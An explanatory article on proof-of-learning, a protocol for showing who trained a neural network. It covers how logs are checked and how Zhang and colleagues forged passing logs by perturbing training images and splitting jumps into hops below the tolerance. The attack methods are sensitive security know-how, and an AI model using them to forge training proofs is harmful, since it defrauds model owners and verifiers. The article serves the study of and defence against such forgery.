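# Spoofing attacks on proof-of-learning

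## How proof-of-learning works and what counts as a spoof

Proof-of-learning (PoL) is a way to show that a particular party trained a particular neural network. During training, that party (the prover) logs copies of the network's weights at regular intervals, along with a list of the data used to get from each copy to the next. A second party (the verifier) can later re-run parts of the training and compare the results with the log. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. Its goal was a log that would take at least as much work to fake as the training itself.

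A spoof is a log that passes the verifier's check but takes less computation to produce than honest training. Jia and colleagues tried several ways of making one, and none took less computation than honest training, but they did not prove that spoofing was impossible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues published a working attack the same year in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021).

### Training as a chain of updates

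A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step the trainer draws a small batch of examples, computes how wrong the network's predictions on them are (the loss), and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in the space of weights along which the loss rises fastest. The step then moves the weights the opposite way:

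W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇L(W_{t−1})

Here W_t is the full set of weights after step t, L is the average loss on that step's batch, and η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so E epochs of S steps each make T = E·S steps. No known formula gives the final weights of a deep network directly, so the trainer has to compute every step. This is why the sequence of weights can serve as evidence of the work.

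The usual test case in this literature is a small one, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet-20 is an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, sorted into ten classes. With batches of 128 images, an epoch takes 390 steps, so 200 epochs take 78,000. Zhang and colleagues reached 90.13% accuracy with this setup.

One use for a proof of training is to establish who owns a stolen model. Training a model like GPT-3 may cost millions of dollars, as PoL's designers note in a companion blog post, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), and an insider can copy the resulting weights in minutes. The owner and the thief then hold identical files, with nothing in them to show who did the training. An older remedy is a watermark, a secret behaviour that the owner trains into the network,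 but watermarking changes the training process and attackers have found ways to remove the mark. PoL only adds logging, without changing training. In an ownership dispute, the owner would be the prover and a court or other legal body would be the verifier.

Jia and colleagues note that PoL does not protect against model extraction, in which a thief sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. The copy has different weights and a real training history of its own, so PoL cannot link it to the original.

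The other situation is training on somebody else's machines. A model owner who splits the work among outside computers has to trust the updates they return, though a worker may have faulty hardware or return bad updates on purpose. Here the worker is the prover and the model owner is the verifier. Such verification is now a commercial concern, and Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* is about checking whether a compute provider followed the exact steps of its task.

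In both cases the simplest check is to do the computation again, and PoL is at bottom a discounted version of that.

### What the prover logs

Formally the log is a tuple (W, I, H, A), and each part has an entry for every training step.

- W holds the weights. The prover saves a full copy, a checkpoint, every k steps and leaves the entries in between empty. The number k is the checkpointing interval.
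- I lists which training examples went into each batch.
- H holds a signature of each batch, computed from the data themselves.
- A holds auxiliary information such as the architecture, the optimizer and the learning rate at each step.

Checkpoints take up nearly all the space in a proof. With k = 100, the ResNet-20 run saves 780 checkpoints, which take about 0.84 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. That is small, but the same number of checkpoints for a network with a billion weights would take about three terabytes. Jia and colleagues halve the storage by keeping each weight in two bytes, which they found adds little error.

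Without the signatures in H, a dishonest prover could submit invented checkpoints, wait for the verifier to ask about one interval, and only then look for data that would turn the checkpoint at its start into the one at its end. The signatures prevent this by acting as commitments, which are published values, usually hashes, that fix a piece of data without revealing it. Since nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash, the prover cannot swap the data after publishing.

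Commitments also let a prover keep the training set private at first. In what the designers call lazy verification, the prover publishes only the signatures and hands over the actual batches if a dispute arises. The verifier then checks the batches against the signatures.

When training ends, the prover encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, signs the result with a private key, and either has it timestamped or posts it to a public ledger. The encryption stops a thief from reading the log and submitting it as their own. The timestamp shows who published first, which defeats a replay attack, where someone copies the whole encrypted log and claims priority. It protects only an owner who published before the thief, and it does not help in the outsourcing case, where nobody disputes who came first.

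### What the verifier checks

After checking the signature and decrypting the log, the verifier examines the starting weights, W_0. Otherwise, a thief could train the stolen network for a few more steps, log those steps accurately, and attribute the network's strong starting performance to a lucky initialisation.

To close this route, the protocol requires the prover to state which recipe from a public list generated the random starting weights. Each recipe implies a distribution, such as a normal distribution around zero with a known spread. The verifier tests every layer of the network with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether a set of numbers plausibly came from a given distribution. If any layer fails, the verifier rejects the log. At a significance level of 0.01, ResNet-20 failed after seven training steps on average, when its accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 10%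 for guessing. A larger network, ResNet-50 on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, failed after a single step. However, the test considers only which values occur in a layer, not their order.

Many real models start from an existing network instead of random weights. For these, Jia and colleagues ask for a chain of trust, in which the log of the new model comes with a valid log for the old one, and so on back to a random start. The chance that an honest prover passes is the product of the chances for every log in the chain, so it falls as the chain gets longer. They left that problem to later work.

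Next comes the replay. For a chosen interval the verifier loads the logged checkpoint W_t, fetches the batches that I lists, checks the data against H, and runs the k updates with the logged learning rates. This gives the verifier's own version of the next checkpoint, W'_{t+k}. The interval passes if

d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. The distance is typically the ℓ2 norm, that is, the square root of the summed squared differences. The quantity on the left is the reproduction error. Each interval starts afresh from a logged checkpoint, so an error in one does not carry into the next.

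Re-running every interval would take as much computation as the training did, so Jia and colleagues proposed top-Q checking. The verifier measures how far the weights moved in each interval of an epoch, which takes only a subtraction, and re-runs the Q intervals with the largest movement. Honest updates tend to be small, because big steps overshoot. A forger has to get from a random starting point to the stolen weights, and they expected the shortcut to appear as an unusually long jump. Random sampling would probably miss a single jump, since with k = 1 and one random check per epoch, the chance of selecting it is 1 in 390. Top-Q checking would select it first because it is the largest.

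The savings depend heavily on k and Q, since the verifier re-runs Q·k steps in each of the E epochs. For the ResNet-20 run of 78,000 steps:

| k | Q | Steps re-run per epoch | Steps re-run in all | Share of training | Checkpoints to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 390 | 200 | 0.3% | 78,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 of 390 | 20,000 | 26% | 780 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 of 390 | 60,000 | 77% | 780 |
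| 390 | 1 | 390 of 390 | 78,000 | 100% | 200 |

The last row is a problem for the scheme. Jia and colleagues recommend saving a checkpoint about once an epoch, because trainers commonly save that often anyway, so the log needs no extra storage. But each epoch then has only one interval, and checking one interval per epoch means repeating the entire training run. Zhang and colleagues noticed this and used k = 100 in their experiments, where Q can be at most 3. With k = 1, the check takes almost no computation, but the log is a hundred times larger than with k = 100.

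The same choice determines how much private data the prover eventually reveals. If every example is equally likely to fall in a checked interval, the verifier can expect to see a fraction 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E of the dataset. With Q = 1, this is about 40% of the images at k = 1. At k = 100 it is practically all of them, so lazy verification delays disclosure without really reducing it.

### How large the tolerance should be

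If replay gave exactly the logged weights every time, δ could be zero. It does not. Graphics processors and the numerical libraries that run on them introduce small random differences, partly because they add long lists of rounded numbers in varying order. Jia and colleagues model this as an extra noise term z_t in every update:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η ∇L(W_t) + z_t

One step's noise is tiny, but each later step starts from slightly wrong weights, so the differences build up. The designers measure this buildup relative to a reference distance, d_ref, which is the distance between the final weights of two networks trained independently with the same architecture and data but different random starts and batch orders. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, d_ref is 71.4 in the ℓ2 norm. The weights of one such network have a norm of about 55, so the two networks are almost as far apart as two perpendicular vectors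 of that length.

Measured against d_ref, replaying single steps gave an error of 0.001. Replaying the whole run from the same initial weights with the same batches gave 0.955. In other words, a verifier who started at W_0 and repeated all 78,000 steps faithfully would end up almost as far from the prover's model as from a stranger's. This is why PoL needs intermediate checkpoints at all. PyTorch's deterministic mode cut the whole-run error to 0.569 and cost more than a percentage point of accuracy. (Exact replay is no longer out of reach: *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports it across three types of NVIDIA processor.)

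These measurements give the condition on the tolerance:

largest honest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

If δ lies below the noise, the verifier rejects honest provers. The largest error matters more than the typical one because an honest log has to pass every check. Suppose each replayed interval has a 99.9% chance of staying within the tolerance, independently of the others. At Q = 1 there are 200 checks, and an honest prover passes them all 82% of the time. At Q = 3 there are 600, and the chance falls to 55%. If δ is as large as d_ref, the check is useless because a checkpoint from an unrelated training run could pass.

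When Zhang and colleagues repeated the honest ResNet-20 run with k = 100, they measured a reproduction error of 0.033 of d_ref, or about 2.4 in absolute terms. Any tolerance from 2.4 to 71 would therefore satisfy the inequality, a thirtyfold range. Jia and colleagues say that the verifier should calibrate δ beforehand, because it depends on the hardware, architecture, dataset, checkpointing interval and training settings. They suggest the average size of a few gradient updates as a rule of thumb, and mention that the law could prescribe acceptable values. The inequality does not account for how far honest training moves the weights in k steps. If δ is larger than that movement, the verifier cannot distinguish a real update from almost no update.

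### The attacker and the four kinds of spoof

In the threat model of Jia and colleagues, the attacker has the final weights and the full training set, and may alter the training set. The attacker also knows the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer and the other training settings. The attacker lacks the random elements of the original run, which are the seeds, the initial weights, the batch order and the noise of the particular hardware. The verifier is assumed to be honest.

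Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks require full access to the training data, give the example of two hospitals that share patient data and train diagnostic models separately. One trains a good model and the other claims it. The attacker has the data legitimately, while the verifier has never seen them. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by the scheme's seven original designers and Congyu Fang, assumes the attacker also knows δ and Q. Fang, Jia and colleagues note that a verifier can keep the dataset secret, and they designed their attacks to work without it.

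Security in PoL is a statement about cost. Write C_T for the cost of honest training, C_V for the cost of verification and C_A for the cost of any route to a passing log other than honest training, counting both computation and storage. The designers require that, on average,

C_V ≤ C_T ≤ C_A

A thief who retrains the network from scratch and logs the run does not break the scheme, because the theft has saved them no work. Jia and colleagues call this an honest spoof. They call a spoof dishonest if its log passes verification and takes less work to produce than training. Only dishonest spoofs matter for the scheme's security, and "spoof" without qualification means a dishonest one.

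Fang and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which is one evaluation of the network on a batch. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so a training step is equivalent to roughly three. Honest training of the ResNet-20 example therefore takes computation equivalent to about 234,000 forward passes, and an attacker has to use less.

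The designers distinguish four kinds of spoof, according to where the forged log ends and whether its steps are genuine.

| Kind | Where the log ends | What the steps are |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | The stolen weights | Exactly the owner's own steps |
| Stochastic | The stolen weights | Valid training steps, but a different sequence from the owner's |
| Structurally correct | The stolen weights | At least one step that honest training could not have produced |
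| Distillation-based | A modified network that performs as well as the stolen one | Valid training steps |

A structurally correct spoof is possible because a log can pass verification without being valid. A log is valid if the verifier could reconstruct all of it. But the verifier re-runs only Q intervals per epoch and accepts errors up to δ, so a false step can go undetected if its interval isn't re-run or its error is within δ. In principle, a verifier could catch it by checking more intervals or setting a smaller δ.

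A stochastic spoof would be a more serious problem. All its steps are real, so a verifier who re-ran every one of them on perfectly reproducible hardware would find nothing wrong. It would violate precedence, the assumption that nobody can make a valid log with little computation after the final weights are known. Fang and colleagues treat ensuring precedence as a separate function of the scheme from detecting false steps. They do not consider distillation-based spoofs.

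The labels have caused some confusion. Zhang and colleagues call their attacks stochastic because the forged log differs from the owner's and passes verification. Fang and colleagues call the same attacks structurally correct because training on the logged data would not produce the forged checkpoints, only ones close enough to fall within the tolerance. Fang and colleagues' usage fits the original definitions better, because those depend on whether the training steps are valid, and a log with invalid steps can still pass.

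## The original argument that spoofing costs as much as training

A thief who copies a trained network knows its final weights, W_T, which an honest trainer does not know at the start. Jia and colleagues focused their security analysis on how much this knowledge would help the thief forge a training log. Because a log is an ordered sequence of weights, they reasoned that an attacker must produce it in one of two directions. Inverse gradient methods start from W_T and work backwards to weights that look like a random start, while directed retraining starts from random weights and works forwards to W_T. They argued that neither approach takes less work than honest training.

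### Working backwards from the stolen weights

An ordinary training step computes W_t from W_{t−1}. To undo it, the attacker takes W_t as given and looks for a W_{t−1} that satisfies

W_{t−1} − W_t − η ∇L(W_{t−1}) = 0

The unknown, W_{t−1}, appears twice in the equation, once by itself and once inside the gradient. The equation is easy to solve for a single weight w with the loss w²/2. The gradient is w, so each training step multiplies the weight by (1 − η), and the attacker reverses the step by dividing by (1 − η). Nobody knows a comparable formula for a deep network, so the attacker has to guess W_{t−1}, compute the left-hand side, adjust the guess and repeat until the result is close to zero. The attacker doesn't need the batch the owner used, because any batch that satisfies the equation gives a genuine training step.

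Each guess requires the gradient at the guessed weights, and computing a gradient is nearly all the work in a training step. Undoing a step therefore requires at least as much computation as performing one, and undoing all 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run requires at least as much as the run did.

Jia and colleagues also measured how much computation spoofing takes in practice. They compared three root-finding routines on a toy model with 22 neurons and chose Newton–Krylov, which converged fastest. They then applied it to LeNet5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. At every learning rate they tried, the solver needed at least ten times as many gradient computations as training. They left improvements to future work, so a better solver might need fewer.

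Each inverted step requires at least one gradient computation, so an attacker could try to reduce the total by taking fewer, longer steps. Jia and colleagues tested this on LeNet5 by inverting 50 steps at a range of learning rates, with 35 repetitions. Above a learning rate of 0.0001, the reproduction error grew quickly after a few steps, so training forwards from the recovered weights no longer led back to the weights where the inversion began. On ResNet-20, 50 inverted steps gave an error of 0.048 of d_ref, compared with 0.001 for honest single steps. On ResNet-50 the error was 0.016. Both would fail at the tolerance Jia and colleagues say they use in practice, which is about a hundredth of the distance between independently trained models.

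The backward path must also end at weights that pass the initialisation test, which checks that they look freshly drawn from a standard distribution. Nothing in the equation ensures this. Jia and colleagues tried an easy case, training networks for only 50 steps and then inverting 50 steps, whereas a real attacker would have to invert tens of thousands. On CIFAR-10 the average p-value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was 0.044, above the 0.01 cut-off, but the lowest was around 10⁻²⁸, and a single failing layer is enough for rejection. On CIFAR-100 even the average was below 10⁻¹².

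An attacker might steer the backward path towards a valid starting point. Jia and colleagues say their analysis of directed methods covers this case, but the attacks they analyse there all run forwards.

### Why the owner's path cannot be guessed

Could the attacker recover the exact sequence of weights that the owner went through? Jia and colleagues answer with entropy, a measure of how much information it takes to say which of many possible outcomes occurred. For a random quantity X with outcome probabilities p(x) it is

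H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

They treat training as a chain in which each state depends only on the one before it, plus the hardware noise z_t. They assume that the noise at every step is independent and has the same distribution. Given the weights before a step, the batch and the settings, the only uncertainty about the weights after it comes from the noise:

H(W_{t+1} | W_t) = H(z_0)

Each training step adds the same amount of entropy, so T steps add T·H(z_0). Because entropy is a logarithm, this linear growth means that the number of possible paths grows exponentially with T. If the noise at each step had only two equally likely values, a run of 78,000 steps would have 2^78,000 equally likely paths, a number with more than 23,000 digits. This fits the finding that even a full replay from the right initial weights with the right batches ends at a distance of 0.955 d_ref from the original.

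For the backward direction they derive a similar formula with one more term:

H(W_{t−1} | W_t) = H(z_0) + H(η ∇L(W_{t−1}) | W_t)

The extra term is positive if more than one earlier state could have led to W_t. In that case, someone reconstructing the training backwards has even more paths to choose from than someone training forwards. Jia and colleagues think deep networks meet this condition, but they left a rigorous check to later work.

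This is a good argument against retraining-based spoofing, where the attacker tries to reproduce the owner's own log. But a thief can submit any sequence that passes verification, because the protocol never compares a submitted log with the original. If many training paths lead to W_T, the attacker has many logs to aim for, and the number of paths does not make an alternative hard to compute, even though it makes the owner's path impossible to guess.

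The formula also depends entirely on hardware noise. On perfectly reproducible hardware, H(z_0) would be zero and the formula would give no growth. The owner's initial weights and batch order would still be secret, but the theorem does not account for that secrecy. The formula assumes identical noise at every step, which Fang and colleagues later called oversimplified.

### Working forwards to the stolen weights

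Jia and colleagues added the initialisation test to stop the simplest forward attack, in which a thief fine-tunes the stolen network for a few steps and claims that its starting weights were a lucky random initialisation. A thief who instead admits that the starting network was pre-trained cannot supply the log that the chain of trust requires for it. The test also catches a thief who first prunes the stolen network, deleting some of its weights, because pruned weights do not look randomly initialised.

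The attacker needs a log that starts from random weights and ends at the stolen network. Jia and colleagues considered splicing two genuine logs together. They trained a network to completion to stand in for the stolen one, then fine-tuned it for one epoch to get a slightly different network with similar accuracy. Separately, they trained another network from random weights for s steps. The forged log consists of this second run followed by the fine-tuning. Every step in it is genuine except the one where the two runs meet. If s is also one epoch, the forgery takes 780 training steps, 1% of the honest run.

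The false step has to jump from a barely trained network to an unrelated, fully trained one. Jia and colleagues measured this jump for different values of s, with a checkpoint at every step, and found that it was always about as long as d_ref and much longer than any genuine update. Top-Q checking therefore finds it with Q = 1, which requires re-running only one step per epoch.

Jia and colleagues also describe how an attacker could hide the jump, so that a splice requiring little compute passes their check. An attacker who knows Q, or who faces a verifier with a small Q, can take Q genuine steps in each epoch with a huge learning rate, and the verifier will re-run those steps instead of the jump. To counter this, they suggest a larger Q, some extra random checks or periodic tests of the model's accuracy, but they did not test these remedies.

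Their last candidate avoids the jump by pulling the weights towards W_T throughout training. The attacker adds a term to the loss:

loss = L(f(x), y) + d(W'_t, W_T)

where f(x) is the network's prediction for the images x, y is the correct labels and W'_t is the attacker's current weights. Each step now reduces the distance to the stolen network as well as the prediction error. The trouble is that the verifier needs the loss function to replay the steps. A loss that contains the final weights before training has produced them gives the forgery away.

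The attacker might then keep the standard loss and put the pull into the training images, by altering them so that ordinary steps happen to lead to W_T. Jia and colleagues ruled this out with one line of calculus:

∇_x d(W'_t, W_T) = 0

In words, changing the images does not change the distance between the current weights and the stolen ones, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. That is correct for the weights before the step, which the images in the batch cannot affect. But the images do affect the weights after the step, which are

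W'_{t+1} = W'_t − η ∇L(W'_t; x)

The distance from W'_{t+1} to W_T depends on x, and an attacker can differentiate it with respect to x by computing a second derivative. Zhang and colleagues started from this observation when they altered training images to forge a log. Jia and colleagues considered searching for suitable images without gradients, and reported that it took far more function evaluations than training.

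The original proof-of-learning paper claims in one sentence, without an experiment, that tuning the learning rate to bring the weights to W_T also fails verification. Fang and colleagues later built a working attack that manipulates the learning rate, but they used it to keep the weights almost unchanged.

### Which spoofs the analysis covers

An attacker is not limited to these two directions. The verifier replays each interval from the logged checkpoint at its start and never learns the order in which the prover wrote the checkpoints. An attacker can therefore choose all the checkpoints first, then look for data or settings that make each interval pass. The data signatures only require the attacker to finish that search before publishing.

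The lower bound on the attacker's computation has a similar gap. The argument is that each genuine step takes one gradient, so forging a log takes at least as many gradients as the log has genuine steps. This equals the computation of honest training only if the forged log has as many steps as the owner's, on batches as large. The attacker chooses both, and the protocol sets no minimum for either. More importantly, the bound does not apply to false steps, because the attacker can make up a checkpoint without computing any gradients.

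Jia and colleagues relied on the tolerance δ and top-Q checking to catch false steps, but the only false step they tested was a single jump of the largest possible size. The distance from a random start to the stolen ResNet-20 is roughly d_ref, or 71.4. With a checkpoint every 100 steps (k = 100), honest replay errors reach about 2.4, so δ must be at least that large. Thirty hops of 2.4 would cover the distance, and the log has 780 intervals. With a checkpoint at every step, δ could be as small as 0.07, and the attacker would need about a thousand hops, but the log would have room for 78,000. Either way, the attacker can divide the jump into hops shorter than δ, with none long enough to stand out in top-Q checking. If the logged data and settings leave the weights almost where they were, the verifier's replay ends within δ of the next checkpoint and the interval passes. The 2021 analysis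 does not estimate the computation needed to produce such a log.

Jia and colleagues compare PoL to proof-of-work, in which a computer shows that it has done computational work by solving a puzzle, such as finding an input whose hash begins with enough zeros. Anyone can check an answer exactly, so any answer that passes is correct. A PoL log, however, can pass without being valid, so even a proof that gradient descent is hard to invert would not show that producing a passing log takes a lot of computation.

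Jia and colleagues make claims of different strengths in different places. Their security requirement covers every strategy other than honest training, and they say it should hold for invalid logs that pass verification. In the abstract, they say their analyses and experiments show that a forger must do at least as much work as gradient descent itself. In the discussion, they go further and present a PoL as a guarantee that only the party who trained a model can claim it. Formally, they state only that inverting a training sequence with numerical root-finding will always take at least as much computation as training, and they call this a conjecture because they knew of no way to prove it. In the companion blog post, they refer only to "the several spoofing procedures we considered".

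Their evidence supports only the narrower wording. The abstract's claim also requires a statement about every algorithm an attacker might use, including ones nobody had thought of in 2021. Fang and colleagues later acknowledged that the first paper had no formal security analysis, and they stated the missing premise as an assumption that any algorithm that takes the training data and W_T and returns a valid log takes, on average, at least as much work as honest training. They could not prove it. Because the assumption concerns only valid logs, a proof would still not rule out false steps that fit within δ.

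## Spoofing by altering the training images

An attacker who builds a log from false steps shorter than δ still needs data that make each interval pass. Zhang and colleagues obtained such data by slightly altering real training images. They borrowed the method from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. To make an adversarial example, an attacker computes how the network's error responds to each pixel, adjusts the pixels accordingly and repeats. The same procedure works for any quantity that depends smoothly on the pixels, including the weights produced by a training step.

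Zhang and colleagues were directly inspired by an attack called deep leakage from gradients. Workers who train a model together often share gradients instead of data. An eavesdropper can recover a worker's private images by starting with dummy images and adjusting them until they produce the gradients the worker shared. A forger can likewise adjust images until they produce a gradient the forger has chosen. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to build three attacks. All three fail if the verifier already has a clean copy of the dataset, because a simple comparison would expose the altered images.

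### Attack I: one altered batch at the end

Attack I starts with ordinary training. The attacker draws random starting weights and takes T' − 1 genuine steps, where T' is the length of the forged log and can be far smaller than the owner's 78,000. For the last step the attacker adds noise R to a batch of images X and looks for the R that minimises

d(W − η ∇L(W; X + R), W_T) + d(R, 0)

Here W denotes the weights before the last step. The first term is the distance remaining to the stolen weights after the step, and the second keeps the noise small so that the images look unchanged. Because the first term contains a gradient, every round of the search needs second derivatives.

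A single step has to cover the same distance as the jump in a spliced log, which is about 71 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.1, that requires a gradient of length 710. For their second attack, Zhang and colleagues measured gradients of length about 8 on unaltered CIFAR-10 batches.

The attack failed. On CIFAR-10, it took about as much computing time as honest training (4,591 seconds against 4,607), but the step ended 0.2796 of d_ref away from the stolen weights, while the largest error in an honest log was 0.0333. On CIFAR-100, the forgery's error was 0.6552 and the largest honest error was 0.3330. The one exception was the ℓ∞ distance, which measures only the largest difference in any single weight. By that measure, the CIFAR-100 forgery's error was 0.1518, below the honest 0.5075. A verifier who used only that distance would have accepted the forgery, but making it took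 slightly longer than training.

Fang and colleagues also tried and failed to build Attack I, and offered a theoretical reason. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 consists of about 270,000, so changing the image can produce only a tiny subset of the possible updates. They add that pixels take only whole-number values from 0 to 255, while weights vary continuously.

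This argument is based on a single image, but the attack alters a whole batch. A batch of 128 images contains 393,216 numbers, more than ResNet-20 has weights, so counting dimensions does not rule out the attack on that network. A solution may still not exist, since the map from pixels to updates is highly non-linear and the noise has to stay small. ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, far more than the numbers in such a batch, which supports Fang and colleagues' argument, although an attacker could enlarge the batch. Requiring pixels to be whole numbers is a weaker obstacle, because the step only has to land within δ of its target.

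Zhang and colleagues have a simpler explanation. Gradient methods are good at making a loss small, but Attack I has to make the gradient of the loss match a prescribed target in every coordinate.

Fang and colleagues also write that Attack I was never evaluated, but the paper has a table of results for it. They may have used an earlier version, since their citation names one fewer author.

### Attack II: images that leave the weights where they are

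The second attack replaces the long jump with jumps shorter than δ. The attacker writes down all the checkpoints, then alters the images so that training on them hardly moves the weights. Each replay therefore ends within δ of the next checkpoint.

The number of checkpoints depends on the distance between the starting weights and the stolen ones, which the attacker can shorten. The initialisation test ignores the order of the values in a layer, so the attacker can draw one value per weight from the permitted distribution, then put the largest where the stolen layer has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. Suppose the stolen weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.05, and the draws are −0.1, 0.2 and 0. In the order drawn, they are 0.57 away from the stolen weights, but rearranged as 0.2, −0.1 and 0, they are only 0.15 away. This arrangement minimises the ℓ2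 distance because the squared distance is Σw² + Σv² − 2Σwv, and Σwv is largest when the values of both are ranked in the same order.

The remaining checkpoints lie at equal distances on the straight line from these starting weights to W_T. For each training step the attacker then adds noise to the images to minimise

d(∇L(W; X + R), 0) + d(R, 0)

and stops when one update moves the weights by less than a small threshold γ. This search converges easily because it resembles ordinary training. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to the correct label, both the loss and its gradient are close to zero. The attacker therefore only has to make each picture easier to recognise, which is the reverse of a normal adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues compare the altered images to "unadversarial examples", such as a landing pad painted so that a drone detects it more reliably.

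On CIFAR-10 the search reduced the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61.13 to 0.12, which shortens each update by a factor of about 22. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, so a network with a starting loss of 0.43 already classifies fairly well. These figures don't show how quickly the search converges at checkpoints where the network is still poor.

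How small the gradient has to be follows from the triangle inequality. Let h be the distance between two neighbouring checkpoints and g the length of the largest gradient during the interval. Replaying k steps moves the weights by at most kηg, so the interval is certain to pass if

h + kηg ≤ δ

A squared gradient length of 0.12 means g ≈ 0.35. With k = 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, the replay drifts by at most 0.35. If the tolerance δ is 2.4, the honest error on CIFAR-10, this leaves room for hops of about 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the replay could drift by 3.5 if all the updates point the same way, which would exceed the tolerance. But the attacker writes the learning rate into the log and so can choose a small one. Fang and colleagues later used a near-zero rate to get the same effect without altering any images.

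The inequality also shows why Attack II is a structurally correct spoof, although Zhang and colleagues call it stochastic. With exact hardware and δ close to zero, every interval would fail verification. Attack I is closer to the border between the two types. If its last step could land exactly on W_T, every step in the log would be reproducible on the altered data, and even the tightest tolerance would not catch it. As designed, though, the search stops once it is within δ of W_T, so the last step is still false.

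### Attack III: altering k batches together

In Attack II the attacker alters the batches of an interval one after another, because each update slightly changes the weights used for the next. Attack III treats all k batches as one large batch and alters them together, computing every gradient at the interval's first checkpoint. The verifier still replays the batches one at a time, so Zhang and colleagues needed to show that this makes only a small difference.

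Write ∇_j for the gradient on batch j and V_j for the verifier's weights after j batches, so that V_0 = W_{t−k}. The attacker's calculation and the verifier's replay are

W'_t = V_0 − η [∇_1(V_0) + ∇_2(V_0) + … + ∇_k(V_0)]

V_k = V_0 − η [∇_1(V_0) + ∇_2(V_1) + … + ∇_k(V_{k−1})]

They differ only in where each gradient is evaluated. Let α be an upper bound on the length of the gradient and β an upper bound on the second derivative, which limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. After j − 1 steps the verifier has moved at most (j − 1)ηα away from V_0, so the gradient on batch j has changed by at most (j − 1)ηαβ. Multiplying by η and adding up over the k batches gives

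‖V_k − W'_t‖ ≤ η²αβ · k(k − 1)/2

Zhang and colleagues print (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 instead, because their proof undercounts the distance travelled by one step. At k = 2 their formula gives zero, although the verifier evaluates the second gradient at weights that have already moved. At k = 100 the correct formula gives 4,950 and theirs gives 4,851, so the error makes no practical difference.

The attacker also has to account for the gap between W'_t and the logged checkpoint W_t, and the search runs until that gap is at most γ − σ, where σ is a safety margin. The full bound, as printed, is

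‖V_k − W_t‖ ≤ η²αβ(k − 1)(k − 2)/2 + γ − σ

If σ is larger than the first term, the verifier's error stays below γ. The altered images barely move the weights, so the gap W'_t − W_t is essentially the distance between consecutive checkpoints. That distance must therefore be less than γ − σ, which is stricter than the bound δ given in the algorithm for placing the checkpoints.

Zhang and colleagues report α = 0.03 and β = 0.025. With k = 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first term is 0.036, about 1.5% of a tolerance of 2.4. But the two values are averages, and the proof needs maxima. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 imply a gradient length of about 0.35 after optimisation, more than ten times their α, and this alone raises the term to 0.42. A larger β would be more damaging, because β has to cover the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, where the curvature of a deep network can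 be far above the average. If β were 2 and α stayed at 0.03, the term would be 2.9, which exceeds the tolerance, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The proof also assumes that the loss has continuous second derivatives. ResNets use units that output zero for negative inputs, so their loss has kinks where no second derivative exists. The corollary is therefore best read as an explanation of why the attack can work, and the evidence for its success comes from measured errors.

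### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the forged log took less time and storage to produce than an honest log and had smaller reproduction errors in all four of the distances that Jia and colleagues had used (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and one based on the angle between weight vectors). A log with smaller errors than an honest one passes at any tolerance δ that admits honest provers, so the attacker doesn't need to know δ. Zhang and colleagues used k = 100 and batches of 128 for both logs and averaged over five runs.

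Besides the two CIFAR tasks, they tested ResNet-18 on ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. This subset had 13,000 training images at 128 by 128 pixels, and the honestly trained network reached 71% accuracy.

| Task | Honest steps | Spoofed steps, Attack II | Spoofed steps, Attack III |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
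| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

Using too few steps leaves consecutive checkpoints too far apart, while using too many makes the attack take longer than honest training. For Attack II on CIFAR-10, only the ℓ∞ distance sets a lower limit on the number of steps, because the errors in the other three distances were below those of honest training throughout.

The lower limit also shows how much the rearranged starting weights help. A thousand steps at k = 100 make ten intervals, so if each hop is at most 2.4, the starting weights lie within about 24 of the stolen ones, a third of d_ref. An ordinary random start would need 30 hops, or 3,000 steps.

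Jia and colleagues had suggested that a verifier might check the accuracy of intermediate checkpoints. In response, Zhang and colleagues added large perturbations to the stolen weights for early checkpoints and small perturbations for later ones, so accuracy along the forged log rose much as it does in honest training.

They also considered a dispute in which the verifier receives both parties' datasets and notices that one is a perturbed copy of the other. To avoid this, they split CIFAR-10 into two halves with no images in common, trained the honest model on one and forged the log from the other. Both attacks still worked, because the attacker doesn't need the owner's images, only ones that the stolen network can learn to recognise with confidence. In another test, the forgery took less time than the honest training even though the honest prover used the fastest of four graphics processors,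 a Tesla V100, and the attacker used the slowest, a Tesla T4.

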